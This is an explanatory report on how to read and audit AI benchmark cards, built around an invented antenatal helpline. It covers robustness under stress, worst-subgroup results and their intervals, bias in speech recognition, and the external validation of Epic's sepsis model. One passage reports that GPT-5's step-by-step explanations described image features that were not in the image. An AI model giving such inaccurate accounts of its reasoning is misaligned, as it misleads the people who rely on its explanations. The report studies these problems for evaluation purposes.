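- **Removing an image that was essential.** On 175 questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the picture, GPT-5 still scored 37.7%, when guessing would give 20%.
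- **Shuffling the answers.** Without the images, GPT-5 fell from 37.7% to 32.0% on those 175 questions. With the images, it rose slightly.
- **Replacing wrong answers with irrelevant ones.** With all four replaced, GPT-5 fell to 20% without the images, which is no better than chance, and rose from 66.3% to 90.9% with them.
- **Swapping the image.** For 40 questions, the researchers used a picture of a different disease from the list, which changed the correct answer. GPT-5 fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, though some of the new pictures may have been harder to read.
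- **Asking for reasoning.** Step-by-step explanations mostly didn't raise scores, and some of them described features that weren't in the image.

GPT-4o scored 3.4% on the questions with an essential image missing, because it usually refused to answer. A clinic would want a model to refuse in that situation, but the accuracy score made GPT-4o look like the worst model in the test. Testers who remove essential input have to count refusals separately from errors.

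### Three ways to describe one drop

The antenatal line fell from 92% to 78%. A vendor can truthfully describe this as a loss of 14 percentage points, as keeping 85% of its performance (78/92), or as 2.75 times as many failures (22/8). The vendor will probably prefer the second description, and a competitor the third.

These measures can also rank products differently. The table below adds the rival bid from earlier and two more invented lines.

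| Line | Normal | Difficult | Points lost | Performance kept | Failures multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antenatal line | 92% | 78% | 14 | 85% | 2.75 |
| Rival bid | 95% | 70% | 25 | 74% | 6 |
| Weak line | 60% | 55% | 5 | 92% | 1.1 |
| Strong line | 99% | 95% | 4 | 96% | 5 |

The weak line looks robust by every measure of change because it had little performance to lose. The strong line is the best product in both conditions, yet it fails five times as often in the difficult one. I would not buy based on any of the last three columns alone, and the card should always show the two original results.

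*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) applies the "performance kept" measure to AI agents. It divides accuracy under stress, such as when a tool times out, by normal accuracy, and caps the result at 1. The paper reports this ratio alongside accuracy, which avoids the problem of the weak line. Gu and colleagues' robustness score shows how seeing only the change can mislead a reader. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 36.7% to 41.7% when the images were swapped, so it counts as perfectly robust. GPT-5 counts as fragile because its accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, even though it still got more of the swapped questions right than GPT-4o did.

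How large an increase in errors looks also depends on the baseline. Marilign and colleagues report that the specialist Amharic model had a word error rate of 79% on a simulated 2G connection with gaps in the audio. They describe this as a 243% increase over the model's 23% error rate on a different collection of read speech, and elsewhere as a 95.6% increase over its 40.6% error rate on clean studio speech from their own benchmark. The second figure better measures the effect of the phone connection, because the first also includes the effect of changing the speakers and subject matter.

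Koh and colleagues make the same point about wheat. A model that counts wheat heads may do worse in a new region because the plants there grow closer together, which could lower its accuracy even if it had trained there. For the antenatal line, the tester should use the same callers and questions in both conditions. If the 1,200 stressed calls contained harder questions than the 1,000 reference calls, noise and weak signals caused only part of the 14-point drop. The size of the drop is also uncertain because of chance, with a 95% interval of about 11 to 17 points if the calls are independent.

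### What happens when the line fails

A failed call can end with an unneeded referral to a nurse or with a wrong answer, and the difference matters a great deal to the caller. In the table, referrals that the caller needed count as successes. The second row covers calls that the line should have handled but passed to a nurse.

| Outcome | Normal (1,000 calls) | Difficult (1,200 calls) |
|---|---|---|
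| Success | 920 (92%) | 936 (78%) |
| Passed to a nurse instead of answered | 60 (6%) | 180 (15%) |
| Wrong answer | 20 (2%) | 84 (7%) |

At 10,000 calls a month, moving from normal to difficult conditions would raise these extra handovers from 600 to 1,500 and wrong answers from 200 to 700. The ministry can plan for the handovers by hiring nurses, but it can't do much about the wrong answers, because the caller and the nurse may not know that anything went wrong.

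Two measures separate these outcomes. *Coverage* is the share of calls that the line handles on its own, including needed referrals. *Accuracy on answered cases* is the share of those calls that it gets right. Under normal conditions, coverage is 94% (940/1,000) and accuracy on answered cases is 98% (920/940). Under difficult conditions, coverage falls to 85% (1,020/1,200) and accuracy on answered cases falls to 92% (936/1,020).

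So a vendor could truthfully advertise 92% accuracy under stress, the same as the line's overall success rate under normal conditions. But the accuracy figure would leave out the 180 callers whom the line passed to a nurse.

A vendor could raise the line's accuracy on answered cases by making it more cautious. If the line answered only the 400 easiest stressed calls and got 392 right, its accuracy on answered cases would be 98%, but its coverage would be just 33%, and the nurses would have to take the other 800 calls. A buyer should therefore never accept this accuracy figure without the coverage figure.

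*AgentEval* (Gao, 2026) gives the same two formulas for a related problem, when an evaluator lacks the evidence to decide whether an agent succeeded. Gao warns that the success rate among decided cases depends on which cases remain decidable, and suggests also giving a range that counts the undecided cases first as failures and then as successes. Treating the 180 handovers this way gives a range of 78% to 93% for the stressed result. The true value to callers depends on how many of them reach a nurse who can help.

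Wrong answers also differ in how much harm they do. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) points out that most failures of AI agents are benign but some are catastrophic, so safety depends on both how often failures happen and how bad they are. Most of the 84 wrong answers might be about clinic opening hours, while one tells a woman who is bleeding to rest at home. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide a rare catastrophic failure. A midwife who is already marking the calls could count the dangerous answers separately.

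The proposed card's failure-handling field gives a rule, such as "hand over to a nurse", but not how often the system follows it. Pant and colleagues include the handover rate among their core measures for speech systems, so the tester should already have the number. A more useful entry would be "Hands over to a nurse; 15% of stressed calls passed on unnecessarily, 7% answered wrongly."

### Choosing the conditions

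The card should name the worst condition and give its result, because an average can hide it. Suppose the tester had split the 1,200 stressed calls equally between crowd noise, old handsets and a weak network, and the line had succeeded in 88%, 84% and 62% of them, respectively. The average would still be 78%, but a district with poor coverage should expect something closer to 62%. Any average should weight each condition by how common it is, since equal weights are arbitrary. If half of the real calls came over a weak network and the rest were split evenly between the other two conditions, the line would succeed about 74% of the time.

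Testing each stress separately helps engineers find the cause of a failure, which is why Tay and colleagues isolate each factor. But *Mega-ASR* (2026) notes that real speech often combines noise, distance, echo and dropped audio, while most benchmarks test single or mild problems. A tester can't add up the separate losses to predict the combined one, because faint speech that is intelligible in a quiet room may be unintelligible in a noisy one. Five stresses, each present or absent, make 32 combinations, so testing them all at 100 calls each would take 3,200 calls. One or two combinations that are common in the buyer's district would be enough for the card, and the separate results can go in the supporting documents.

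Simulation lets a tester replay the same call with and without noise, and it protects privacy. Marilign and colleagues studied real calls to Ethio Telecom but couldn't publish them because they contained names, phone numbers and payment details. Instead, they recorded eight speakers in a studio and degraded the recordings by computer. They acknowledge that this may miss some effects of real networks.

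Simulated speakers are a bigger risk than simulated noise. Tay and colleagues compared recordings of real children with artificial child voices reading the same words. The recogniser Whisper Large V3 had an error rate of 3.7% on the artificial voices and 21.7% on the real ones, which contained hesitations and unsteady pronunciation. Simulated callers can also make mistakes. Ray and colleagues reviewed 91 failed conversations and attributed 79% to 90% of the failures to the voice agent and the rest to other parts of the test. A sensible compromise is to run most of the stress test on altered recordings of real callers, then check the result against a smaller set of calls from the field.

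The vendor shouldn't set the severity of the test, because it benefits from an easy one. The buyer could measure noise and signal strength at a sample of clinics and fix the test conditions before any vendor runs the test. It should also keep the exact recordings private. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage researchers from training on the corruptions in their test, because the test is supposed to measure how a model handles corruptions that weren't in its training data. Marilign and colleagues cut the Amharic model's error rate on the simulated 2G connection from 79% to 61% by training it on more speech, some of it with simulated phone damage, but nobody knows how much of that improvement would carry over to real calls.

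### The missing severe result

Pant and colleagues require a result for severe conditions, but their card has no field for it, and they don't define where "stressed" ends and "severe" begins. A vendor who tests severe conditions has no obvious place to report the result, and including it in the stressed average would make the product look worse than a rival product that wasn't tested under them.

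The omission matters because the best product can change again as conditions get worse. In the Amharic tests, a different recogniser had the lowest word error rate at each of these three levels:

| Condition | Best recogniser | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Clean studio speech | OmniASR-LLM-7B | 31.6% |
| Simulated phone calls of varying quality | Ethio-ASR-Amharic | 50.7% |
| Simulated 2G with gaps in the audio | OmniASR-CTC-7B | 68.0% |

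On the 2G connection, even the best recogniser gets two words in three wrong, so it is of little use. The buyer then needs to know whether the line stops attempting to answer and passes the call to a nurse. Suppose two lines each take 300 calls under severe conditions. One succeeds in 120, passes 165 to a nurse and gives 15 wrong answers. The other succeeds in 150, passes on 30 and gives 120 wrong answers. The second has the higher success rate, 50% against 40%, but it misinforms eight times as many callers. The field for severe conditions should therefore give the number of wrong answers as well as successes.

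Tay and colleagues added echo to recordings and found that one speech recogniser's average error rate rose gradually, while the error rate for its worst tenth of utterances rose faster. They suggest finding the level of echo at which the error rate for the worst tenth starts to climb steeply, and having the system abstain beyond that limit. A vendor could find the equivalent limit for the antenatal line, and the tester could set the severe condition just past it to check that calls go to a nurse.

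## How is the worst-served group found, and how certain is its result?

The antenatal line succeeded in 78% of its 1,200 calls under difficult conditions, but in only 61 of 100 calls for its worst-served group. To find that group, the tester sorted the calls by language and site, calculated the success rate for each of the twelve combinations, and put the lowest on the card. The result depends heavily on how the tester drew the groups and how many calls each one had.

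### What the figure measures

The worst-subgroup result is an average over one group of users. Suppose that two of the line's other groups scored 72% and 74%, and the remaining nine scored 81% each. A vendor could then quote several figures that sound alike:

| Figure | Value for the invented line |
|---|---|
| Worst-subgroup result | 61% success, for one language at one site |
| Worst case | One dangerous answer, such as telling a woman who is bleeding to rest at home |
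| Average drop under stress | 14 points, from 92% to 78% for all callers |
| Fairness gap | 20 points, between the best groups (81%) and the worst (61%) |

A line can have a small fairness gap and still serve every group poorly. For example, a line that succeeded in 55% of calls for every group would have no gap, but it would serve everyone worse than this line serves its worst-served group.

A group's average can also look fine when some of its members get bad answers. Meng (2026), in *Failure-Centered Runtime Evaluation for Deployed Trilingual Public-Space Agents*, tested a digital receptionist in the lobby of a financial institution. In the April 2026 pilot, the receptionist answered 27 equivalent questions in each of Mandarin, Cantonese and English, and an AI judge scored each answer out of 24. Cantonese had the lowest average of the three languages, at 22.89, only slightly below the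 overall average of 23.15. But one Cantonese answer scored only 15, while the English and Mandarin answers to the same question scored 24 and 23. The judge still gave the Cantonese answer a risk rating of "excellent".

In the pilot, the worst-subgroup result is 22.89 and the worst observed case is 15, and a buyer would want both. The pilot is too small to show that the receptionist serves Cantonese speakers worse in general. On another question, the Cantonese answer scored higher than the English one, 24 to 19.

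### Normal or difficult conditions?

Pant and colleagues define this entry on their card as the "lowest disclosed subgroup or site result", which vendors should report separately from the average drop under stress. They don't say whether it should come from the normal test or the difficult one. The choice can change both the number and the group, as it does for these two invented groups:

| Group | Normal | Difficult |
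|---|---|---|
| Language A, hill clinic | 90% | 61% |
| Language B, market town | 84% | 74% |

The recogniser handles language A well, but the phone signal at the hill clinic is poor. It handles language B less well, but the market town has a good signal. If 84% and 61% are the lowest results in their columns, the vendor could put either on the card and still follow the definition. A committee that compared one vendor's 84% with another's 61% might reject the better line. It might also send extra nurses to the market town when the hill clinic needs them more.

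This can happen with real systems. Tay and colleagues found that an old mobile-phone format hurt recognition of Korean far more than recognition of English. The card should therefore give the lowest result under each condition and name the group that had it.

The word "disclosed" is a problem too. A vendor could test twelve groups, disclose five, and truthfully report the lowest of the five.

### How large the gaps are in real systems

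Researchers have studied these gaps most thoroughly in speech recognition. In 2020, a team mostly from Stanford University ran interviews with 42 white and 73 Black speakers in the US through recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The average word error rate was 19% for white speakers and 35% for Black speakers, as RAIN News reported. Stanford Engineering's *Automated speech recognition systems often misinterpret black speakers* gives a figure more useful to a buyer: the recognisers got at least half the words wrong in over 20% of the Black speakers' samples, but in fewer than 2% of the white speakers'. Error rates were highest for African American men, so a tester who grouped speakers only by race would have understated the worst result.

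The worst-served group varies by product. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) measured word error rates for four ethnic groups in the Pacific Northwest, including the Yakama, a Native American people, and "ChicanX" speakers, who are Americans of Mexican descent.

| Recogniser | African American | Caucasian American | ChicanX | Yakama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 9% | 7% | 13% | 12% |
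| Apple | 24% | 14% | 24% | 24% |
| Google | 26% | 16% | 21% | 23% |
| IBM | 21% | 21% | 35% | 23% |

Google's recogniser did worst on African American speakers, while Amazon's and IBM's did worst on ChicanX speakers. A buyer who tested only the group that had fared worst with a previous supplier could miss the group that fares worst with the new one. Amazon's result for its worst group (13%) was better than any other company's result for its best group, which is a good reason to look at the worst result as well as the gap between groups.

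Newer recognisers have not reliably closed these gaps. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight collections of accented English. In each collection, they compared a standard US or British accent with the accent that had the highest average error rate. The average gap ranged from 9 to 26 percentage points and shrank significantly over time in only two collections. A newer system could also be much worse than an older one. On one set of sentences read by speakers with an accent from Nkore, a Ugandan language, Meta's MMS had an error rate 65 points higher than that of the system released before it.

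Metzger and colleagues chose the comparison accent because systems had done badly on it, which exaggerates the gaps somewhat. But chance in that choice wouldn't explain why gaps this large persisted across so many systems. As a reason for the lack of progress, they point out that only 12 of the 61 evaluations in the developers' own technical reports took any account of accent diversity.

The antenatal line has more in common with *Voice of India* (Bhogale, Dhir and colleagues, 2026), a test of 14 recognisers on unscripted phone conversations in 15 Indian languages. The best recogniser overall, Sarvam Audio, had an error rate of 5.0% in Hindi and 24.8% in Maithili. Averaged over four models, error rates ranged from about 4% in one district to 44% in another.

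Sometimes a buyer can fix the problem by changing supplier. In *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition for Indian Languages in Agricultural Contexts* (2026), Google's recogniser had the lowest word error rate on farmers' speech in Hindi, at 16.2%, but its error rate in Odia was 70.7%. A Microsoft set-up that first separated the speakers had an error rate of 35.1% in Odia.

For other groups, no product may be good enough. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) tested eleven dictation systems on 220 clips in languages other than English. Every system had an error rate above 30% on 21 of the clips, 20 of them in Emirati or Saudi Arabic. Arabic dialects have no standard spelling, so some of what was counted as errors may be acceptable transcription. Even so, a ministry with many callers who speak these dialects should probably plan for human operators instead of running another tender.

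### Choosing the groups

Pant and colleagues ask for results by language, site, device and any other relevant group. A tester will usually also consider sex and age, but can't test every combination. The line's twelve groups could come from four languages at three sites. Splitting the callers by sex, three age bands and two types of phone as well would make 144 groups, with about eight of the 1,200 calls in each.

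Evidence from similar services can narrow the list of groups to check. In *Voice of India*, error rates were only 3 to 4 points higher for men than for women, and differences by income were also small. Language and place mattered far more, especially in combination. Chhattisgarhi speakers living in Tamil Nadu, far from their home region, faced error rates of 55% to 65%, although the two best systems averaged under 18% on Chhattisgarhi as a whole. A tester who grouped callers only by language would have missed these migrants. The finding may rest on few people, since the whole dataset has only 349 Chhattisgarhi speakers.

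An untested group can't appear on the card, however badly the product serves it. There are several ways for a group to drop out of the results:

- **The product doesn't support it.** Sarvam Audio's worst language in *Voice of India* was Maithili, at 24.8%. If the company stopped supporting Maithili, its worst result would improve to 20.9%, for Bhojpuri, without any change to the software.
- **The group is small.** Analysts often leave out small groups or merge them into a category such as "other", according to *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024). The merged category may combine people with very different problems.
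- **The label is wrong.** Rahman (2026), in *PashtoTTS-Bench*, found that the recogniser Whisper Large V3 labelled none of the Pashto audio he checked as Pashto. A tester who used Whisper to sort calls by language would have no Pashto group, even if many callers spoke Pashto.

Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, offer a method that doesn't need groups to be named in advance. The tester chooses a group size, such as 10% of callers, and a set of recorded attributes, such as age, language and signal strength. The method first estimates how performance varies with those attributes, then finds the average performance for the worst-served 10%. It can pick up combinations nobody thought to list, such as older callers with a weak signal. But it can't find a problem linked to an unrecorded attribute, and a result for "the worst-served 10%"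 is harder to act on than a result for a named clinic.

For most purchases, the buyer should ask the people who will use the service which groups to include, and fix the list before any vendor runs the test. Bhat, Hamna and colleagues did something similar for chatbots in India in *Samiksha*. They interviewed 14 civil society organisations about what to test, then paid native speakers to write questions in 11 languages. One question came from someone whose gynaecologist tells her mother everything. A vendor working from a list of languages and districts probably wouldn't think to test the service on callers who need to keep their questions from their families.

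### How much of the 61% is luck?

The simple confidence interval used for the reference result works badly for small groups with very high or very low scores. If all 25 of a group's calls succeeded, the estimated standard error would be zero, so the interval would run from 100% to 100%. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) warns that this fault can make analysts too confident about small groups. The Wilson interval avoids this fault and gives 87% to 100% for the same 25 calls.

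For a success rate *p* from *n* calls, the Wilson interval is

(*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With *p* = 0.61 and *n* = 100, the midpoint is 0.606 and the interval extends 0.094 either side, from about 51% to 70%.

That interval assumes the tester chose this group before seeing the results, but the tester chose it because it had the lowest result of the twelve. A group can come last because the line serves it badly, because its sample happened to contain difficult calls, or both. *Selective and marginal selective inference for exceptional groups* (2025) explains that ordinary estimates are biased for a group picked in this way. The group's true rate is therefore probably somewhat above 61%.

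The Bonferroni correction is a simple way to allow for the choice. It divides the permitted 5% chance of error among the twelve groups. Each group's interval then needs a confidence level of about 99.6% (1 − 0.05/12), so *z* rises from 1.96 to about 2.87, and the interval for 61 out of 100 becomes 47% to 74%. The chance that all twelve intervals contain their groups' true rates is now at least about 95%, so the tester can quote the interval for whichever group did worst.

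This corrected interval includes both of the floors considered earlier, 60% and 65%, but lies entirely below 78%. If every group truly had a success rate of 78%, at least one of the twelve would score 61 or lower in only about one test in a thousand. The line almost certainly serves this group worse than average, though perhaps by only a few points.

Those calculations assume that the calls are independent. If five people had made 20 calls each, with the same modest correlation as in the example of the 50 volunteers, the corrected interval would run from 37% to 80%, and the committee could no longer rule out that the group is served as well as everyone else.

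*Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) works through a similar case, with 700 segments of data from ten participants. The system was right on 85.7% of segments. An interval that treated the segments as independent ran from 82.9% to 88.1%, but one that allowed for repeated data from the same people ran from 67.7% to 91.6%. The average of the ten participants' scores was only 69.1%, because those who contributed more segments tended to have better results. The card should therefore give the number of people in the worst-served group as well as the number of calls.

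### Why testing fewer groups looks better

Suppose a line serves every group equally well, with a true success rate of 78%. With 100 calls per group, each result has a standard error of about 4.1 points. On average, the lowest of twelve such results will be about 1.63 standard errors below the true rate, at roughly 71%. The card would show a worst group seven points below average, even though no group was served worse than any other.

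| Groups tested | Calls per group | Expected lowest result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 | 78% |
| 3 | 400 | 76% |
| 3 | 100 | 74% |
| 12 | 100 | 71% |
| 12 | 25 | 64% |

A vendor who tests three groups of 100 will therefore tend to report a result about three points better than a vendor who tests twelve, even if their products are identical. The difference grows if one group is badly served. A vendor who picks three of the twelve groups at random has a one-in-four chance of including that group, and one who knows where the product is weak can leave it out.

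Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, show that the choice of worst group can be unstable. They studied language models that detect toxic comments, contradictions between sentences, and toxic comments in several languages. For each task, they repeatedly drew new samples from the test data and checked which group had the worst result. In two tasks, the original worst group came last in about nine out of ten samples. In the other task, where the groups were eight identities mentioned in online comments, it came last in fewer than half. The groups within each test had similar numbers of examples, so small groups don't explain the instability.

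The same bias affects the fairness gap, and is larger there because both ends of the gap are extremes. If all twelve groups truly succeeded 78% of the time, the best and worst results would still differ by about 13 points on average. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found that every common measure of disparity they examined overstates the true differences between groups. In one model that predicts who earns more than $50,000 a year, the share of high earners that the model identified seemed to vary significantly by race and by age. After correcting for the bias, they couldn't rule out that the share was the same for every group.

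A committee still should not dismiss bad results for small groups as noise, because a real problem is also easier to miss when there are few calls.

### What to ask the tester for

A minimum sample for each group would help most. At a success rate near 61%, about 200 independent calls per group would narrow the corrected interval to roughly 10 percentage points on either side. Twelve groups would need 2,400 calls, twice as many as the line's stressed test.

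A cheaper option is to test all twelve groups with 100 calls each, then retest the lowest one with 300 new calls. Since the new calls weren't used to choose the group, the ordinary interval applies to them. If the line succeeded in 201 of the 300 (67%), the interval would be about 61% to 72%. The committee should expect the second result to be higher than the first, and shouldn't treat the rise as evidence that the vendor has improved the product.

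Some groups will always be too small for this. The tester can then use a *pooled estimate*, which combines the group's own result with results from other groups. *SureMap* (2024) describes the two extremes: using each group's own average, which is noisy for small groups, and using the overall average for every group, which removes most of the noise but is wrong if the groups really differ.

A compromise for the antenatal line would be to move each group's result part of the way towards the overall average. The twelve invented results have a variance of about 38 (in squared percentage points), and chance alone would produce about 17 of that, or 44%. The tester therefore moves each result 44% of the way, which raises the worst group from 61% to about 68%. The structured regression paper describes a more refined method, which gives usable estimates even for groups with fewer than 25 observations.

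Pooling is more accurate on average, but it can hide the group that the entry is meant to reveal. If the hill clinic has an unusually bad phone signal, results from other clinics are of little use in estimating its result. The card should show the group's own result and its interval, and leave the pooled estimate to the supporting documents. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) averages the three lowest groups to get a steadier figure, but that average also belongs in the supporting documents. For this line it would be 69%, and a reader wouldn't know that one group was at 61%.

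*PazaBench* (Muchai, Mwangi and colleagues, 2026) lists the sample size for each of 39 African languages alongside the scores of 52 speech recognisers, so readers can see which results rest on few samples. A complete entry for the antenatal line might read: "Language A at the hill clinic, under stress: 61 of 100 calls from 80 callers. Lowest of 12 groups set by the buyer; 95% interval 47–74%, corrected for choosing the lowest. Not tested: callers under 18." The interval treats the calls as independent, which is reasonable when few people called more than once.

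### When a vendor claims to have improved the worst result

When a vendor updates a product, the new card may show a higher worst-subgroup score. Marchenko and Somov studied such gains by rewriting the instructions given to a language model and measuring how its worst-subgroup score changed. For the toxic comments in English, the best of 36 rewrites raised the score by 1.9 percentage points. Chance alone would have produced a gain of 2.7 points, so there was no evidence of a real improvement. A buyer should ask how many versions the vendor tried before choosing the one on the card.

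The lowest score can also understate a real gain. In the multilingual task, one rewrite raised the score for Amharic, originally the lowest-scoring language, by 6.1 points. German then had the lowest score, so the worst-group score rose by only 2.4 points. An updated card should therefore give the new score for the group that was originally worst, along with the new lowest score.

Four rewrites significantly improved the score of the group that had originally scored worst. Marchenko and Somov tried the same four on two other language models, where none of the gains carried over and some became significant losses. If a vendor changes the language model inside the antenatal line, the tester has to test every group again, including those the vendor had already fixed.

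## How strong is the evidence, and who produced it?

The invented card gives the antenatal line's evidence status as "Pilot validated, one district". A committee can tell from this that people have used the line outside a laboratory, but not what the pilot measured, how well the line did, or who marked the calls.

### What the three labels mean

Pant and colleagues offer three labels but don't define them. These working definitions seem close to what they intend:

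- **Lab only.** The tester used recordings, simulated users or stored data, and nobody relied on the system's output.
- **Pilot validated.** People used the system for its real purpose at one site or in one district, and someone measured the workflow metric.
- **Multisite validated.** The same happened at several sites that differ in ways likely to affect the result, such as language, equipment or staffing.

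Some cases are still hard to label. Suppose a pilot finds that 90% of callers were satisfied, but nobody checks whether the answers were correct. A caller who is wrongly told that her bleeding is harmless may hang up feeling reassured. By the definitions above, the line is still "lab only". But a vendor that has served callers in a real district will probably call it "pilot validated", and the proposed card doesn't rule that out.

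A vendor might test its phone line in five districts but have its own staff pick the clinics, train the nurses and mark the calls. The test covers five sets of callers and phone signals, so it deserves the multisite label. But if the staff wrongly count every handover as a success, they will repeat that error in all five districts, making the results look reassuringly consistent.

If the vendor piloted release 2.1 and now sells release 2.3, the pilot is evidence about a different product. A new greeting hardly matters, but a new speech recogniser can matter a lot, as it did for one language model in the FormBharo experiment. Replaying recordings of the pilot calls through release 2.3 takes little work and is worth doing, but a recorded caller can't answer a new follow-up question. The evidence for release 2.3 is therefore lab only until people use it.

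A system can be labelled "multisite validated" even if a study at many sites finds that it works badly, because researchers call a test on new patients a "validation" whatever the result. Most committee members will take "validated" to mean "passed". Changing the word to "tested" would remove that misunderstanding, but the label would still only record where the system was tested.

### A sepsis model that did badly in an outside test

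Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, released a model that scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis. Epic had developed and validated it on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model.

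Researchers at the University of Michigan then checked the model on their own hospital's patients. Their study, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, appeared in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2021 and covered 38,455 hospitalisations between December 2018 and October 2019. The model calculated a score every 15 minutes, and the researchers counted a score of 6 or more as an alert.

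The researchers used the area under the curve, or AUC, to measure how well the scores separated patients with sepsis from those without it. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. Epic's information sheet reported an AUC of 0.76 or better, but the researchers found 0.63.

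Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalisations. The model caught 843 of these cases and missed 1,709, a sensitivity of 33%. It raised alerts for 6,971 patients in total, about 12% of whom had sepsis. Only 183 of the 843 had not already received timely antibiotics, or one for every 38 patients flagged.

Karandeep Singh, one of the study's leaders, traced the gap to how Epic had defined sepsis. Healthcare Innovation reported that Epic had counted the cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict the sepsis that clinicians had recognised, at the time they recognised it. Testing at three health systems could not reveal this problem, and adding more would not have helped as long as the testers used the same definition everywhere.

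Epic objected that the researchers had set the alert threshold too low. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* quotes the company as saying that a low threshold suits a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, while a higher one would give ward doctors and nurses fewer false alarms. Epic added that the model would probably have found 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. Hospitals do need to choose their own thresholds, but a higher one would have missed even more cases, and the AUC of 0.63 doesn't depend on the threshold.

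Epic could truthfully have put "multisite validated" on a benchmark card in 2018, if records from three health systems count as three sites. The Michigan test covered only one health system, so it would rank lower under these labels, even though it was much better evidence for a hospital deciding whether to trust the alerts.

### What has happened to the model since

In later studies, the performance of the first version of the Epic sepsis model varied widely between sites. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that AUCs in outside tests ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. One of those studies covered nine hospitals in a single network and found that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan IHPI's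 *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems and ran the old version silently alongside it (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*).

| Version | Tester | AUC |
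|---|---|---|
| 1 | Epic | At least 0.76 |
| 1 | Michigan researchers, 2021 | 0.63 |
| 1 | Researchers at four health systems, 2026 | 0.65 to 0.84 |
| 2 | Epic | 0.83 to 0.86 |
| 2 | Researchers at four health systems, 2026 | 0.82 to 0.92 |

Version 2 performed better than version 1 at every site, and Epic's own figures for version 2 were roughly accurate. So a vendor's test can be sound, but a buyer couldn't have known from the label that Epic's figures were accurate for version 2 and not for version 1.

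Despite the good AUCs, a hospital still has to set its own alert threshold. Wong and colleagues set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases they analysed. On the model's scale of 0 to 100, that threshold was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many patients or overwhelm its staff with alerts. Even with thresholds set for each site, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

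The 60% figure also excludes patients who developed sepsis in the first hour and had no blood count, because the model's scores are unreliable in that hour without one. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. The model gave them no usable warning, so it caught about 42% of all cases there (60% of the remaining 70%).

In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, but more than 100 organisations were still using the old one. The better results are for version 2, so they don't apply to those organisations. All four health systems in the study had tuned version 2 locally, so the results give little evidence of how it performs without tuning. The study also didn't measure whether fewer patients died.

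### Keeping the result apart from the evidence

*AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a much finer scale for AI agents, covering 40 capabilities such as stopping after a set number of steps or waiting for approval before taking a serious action. An assessor rates each capability from 0 (absent) to 3 (strong) and separately records what evidence supports the rating. The table applies the paper's evidence levels to the antenatal line's rule for handing calls to a nurse.

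| Level | Source of the evidence | What it could be for the handover rule |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | None that the assessor could check | The vendor refuses access |
| E1 | Documentation | The manual describes the rule |
| E2 | Code or configuration | The rule is in the software |
| E3 | The developer's own runs, checked for tampering | The vendor supplies records of test calls that reached a nurse |
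| E4 | A published test that anyone can repeat | A rival or a university can replay the calls |
| E5a | The assessor's own test environment | The assessor makes its own calls to the line |
| E5b | A test by a party independent of both developer and assessor | An outside laboratory makes the calls |

A vendor whose excellent handover rule exists only in the manual would get a rating of 3 at level E1. A committee might well prefer a vendor with a rating of 2 at E5b, which means that its rule is adequate and an outside laboratory has tested it.

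The scheme also combines ratings and evidence into an overall score, which partly undoes the separation between them. It divides each rating by 3 and multiplies the result by a credit for the evidence, such as 0.50 for documentation or 0.70 for code. A strong feature known only from documentation scores 0.50, while an adequate feature visible in the code scores 0.47 (2/3 × 0.70). Because such different cases can score almost the same, Naik and colleagues report the ratings and evidence alongside the score. They also set limits that a high score can't override. Agents are graded from 0 to 7 "stripes", and none can get more than two until someone has demonstrated its main safety behaviours in actual runs.

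Several of their reporting rules would suit a benchmark card. A result applies to one release and lapses when the next comes out. After twelve months, nobody can reuse the result without reassessing the agent. Each report identifies the assessor as first party (the developer), second party (an organisation adopting the agent) or third party (independent of both). If the assessor couldn't check a requirement, the report gives a range instead of treating the requirement as failed. On the antenatal card, this would distinguish a line that mishandled emergency calls from one that nobody had tested on them.

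The scale isn't ready for use in purchasing. Naik and colleagues tried it on 30 public code repositories, using AI judges that read only code and documentation, so the upper evidence levels remain untested. Eighteen of the agents received a level, and 17 of those received a single stripe. The judges had not seen enough files to decide the other twelve. When the judges reviewed the same evidence again, 27 of 30 levels stayed the same, but only 11 of 22 did when the selection of evidence changed. Naik and colleagues state that nobody should use the levels to accept an agent for deployment.

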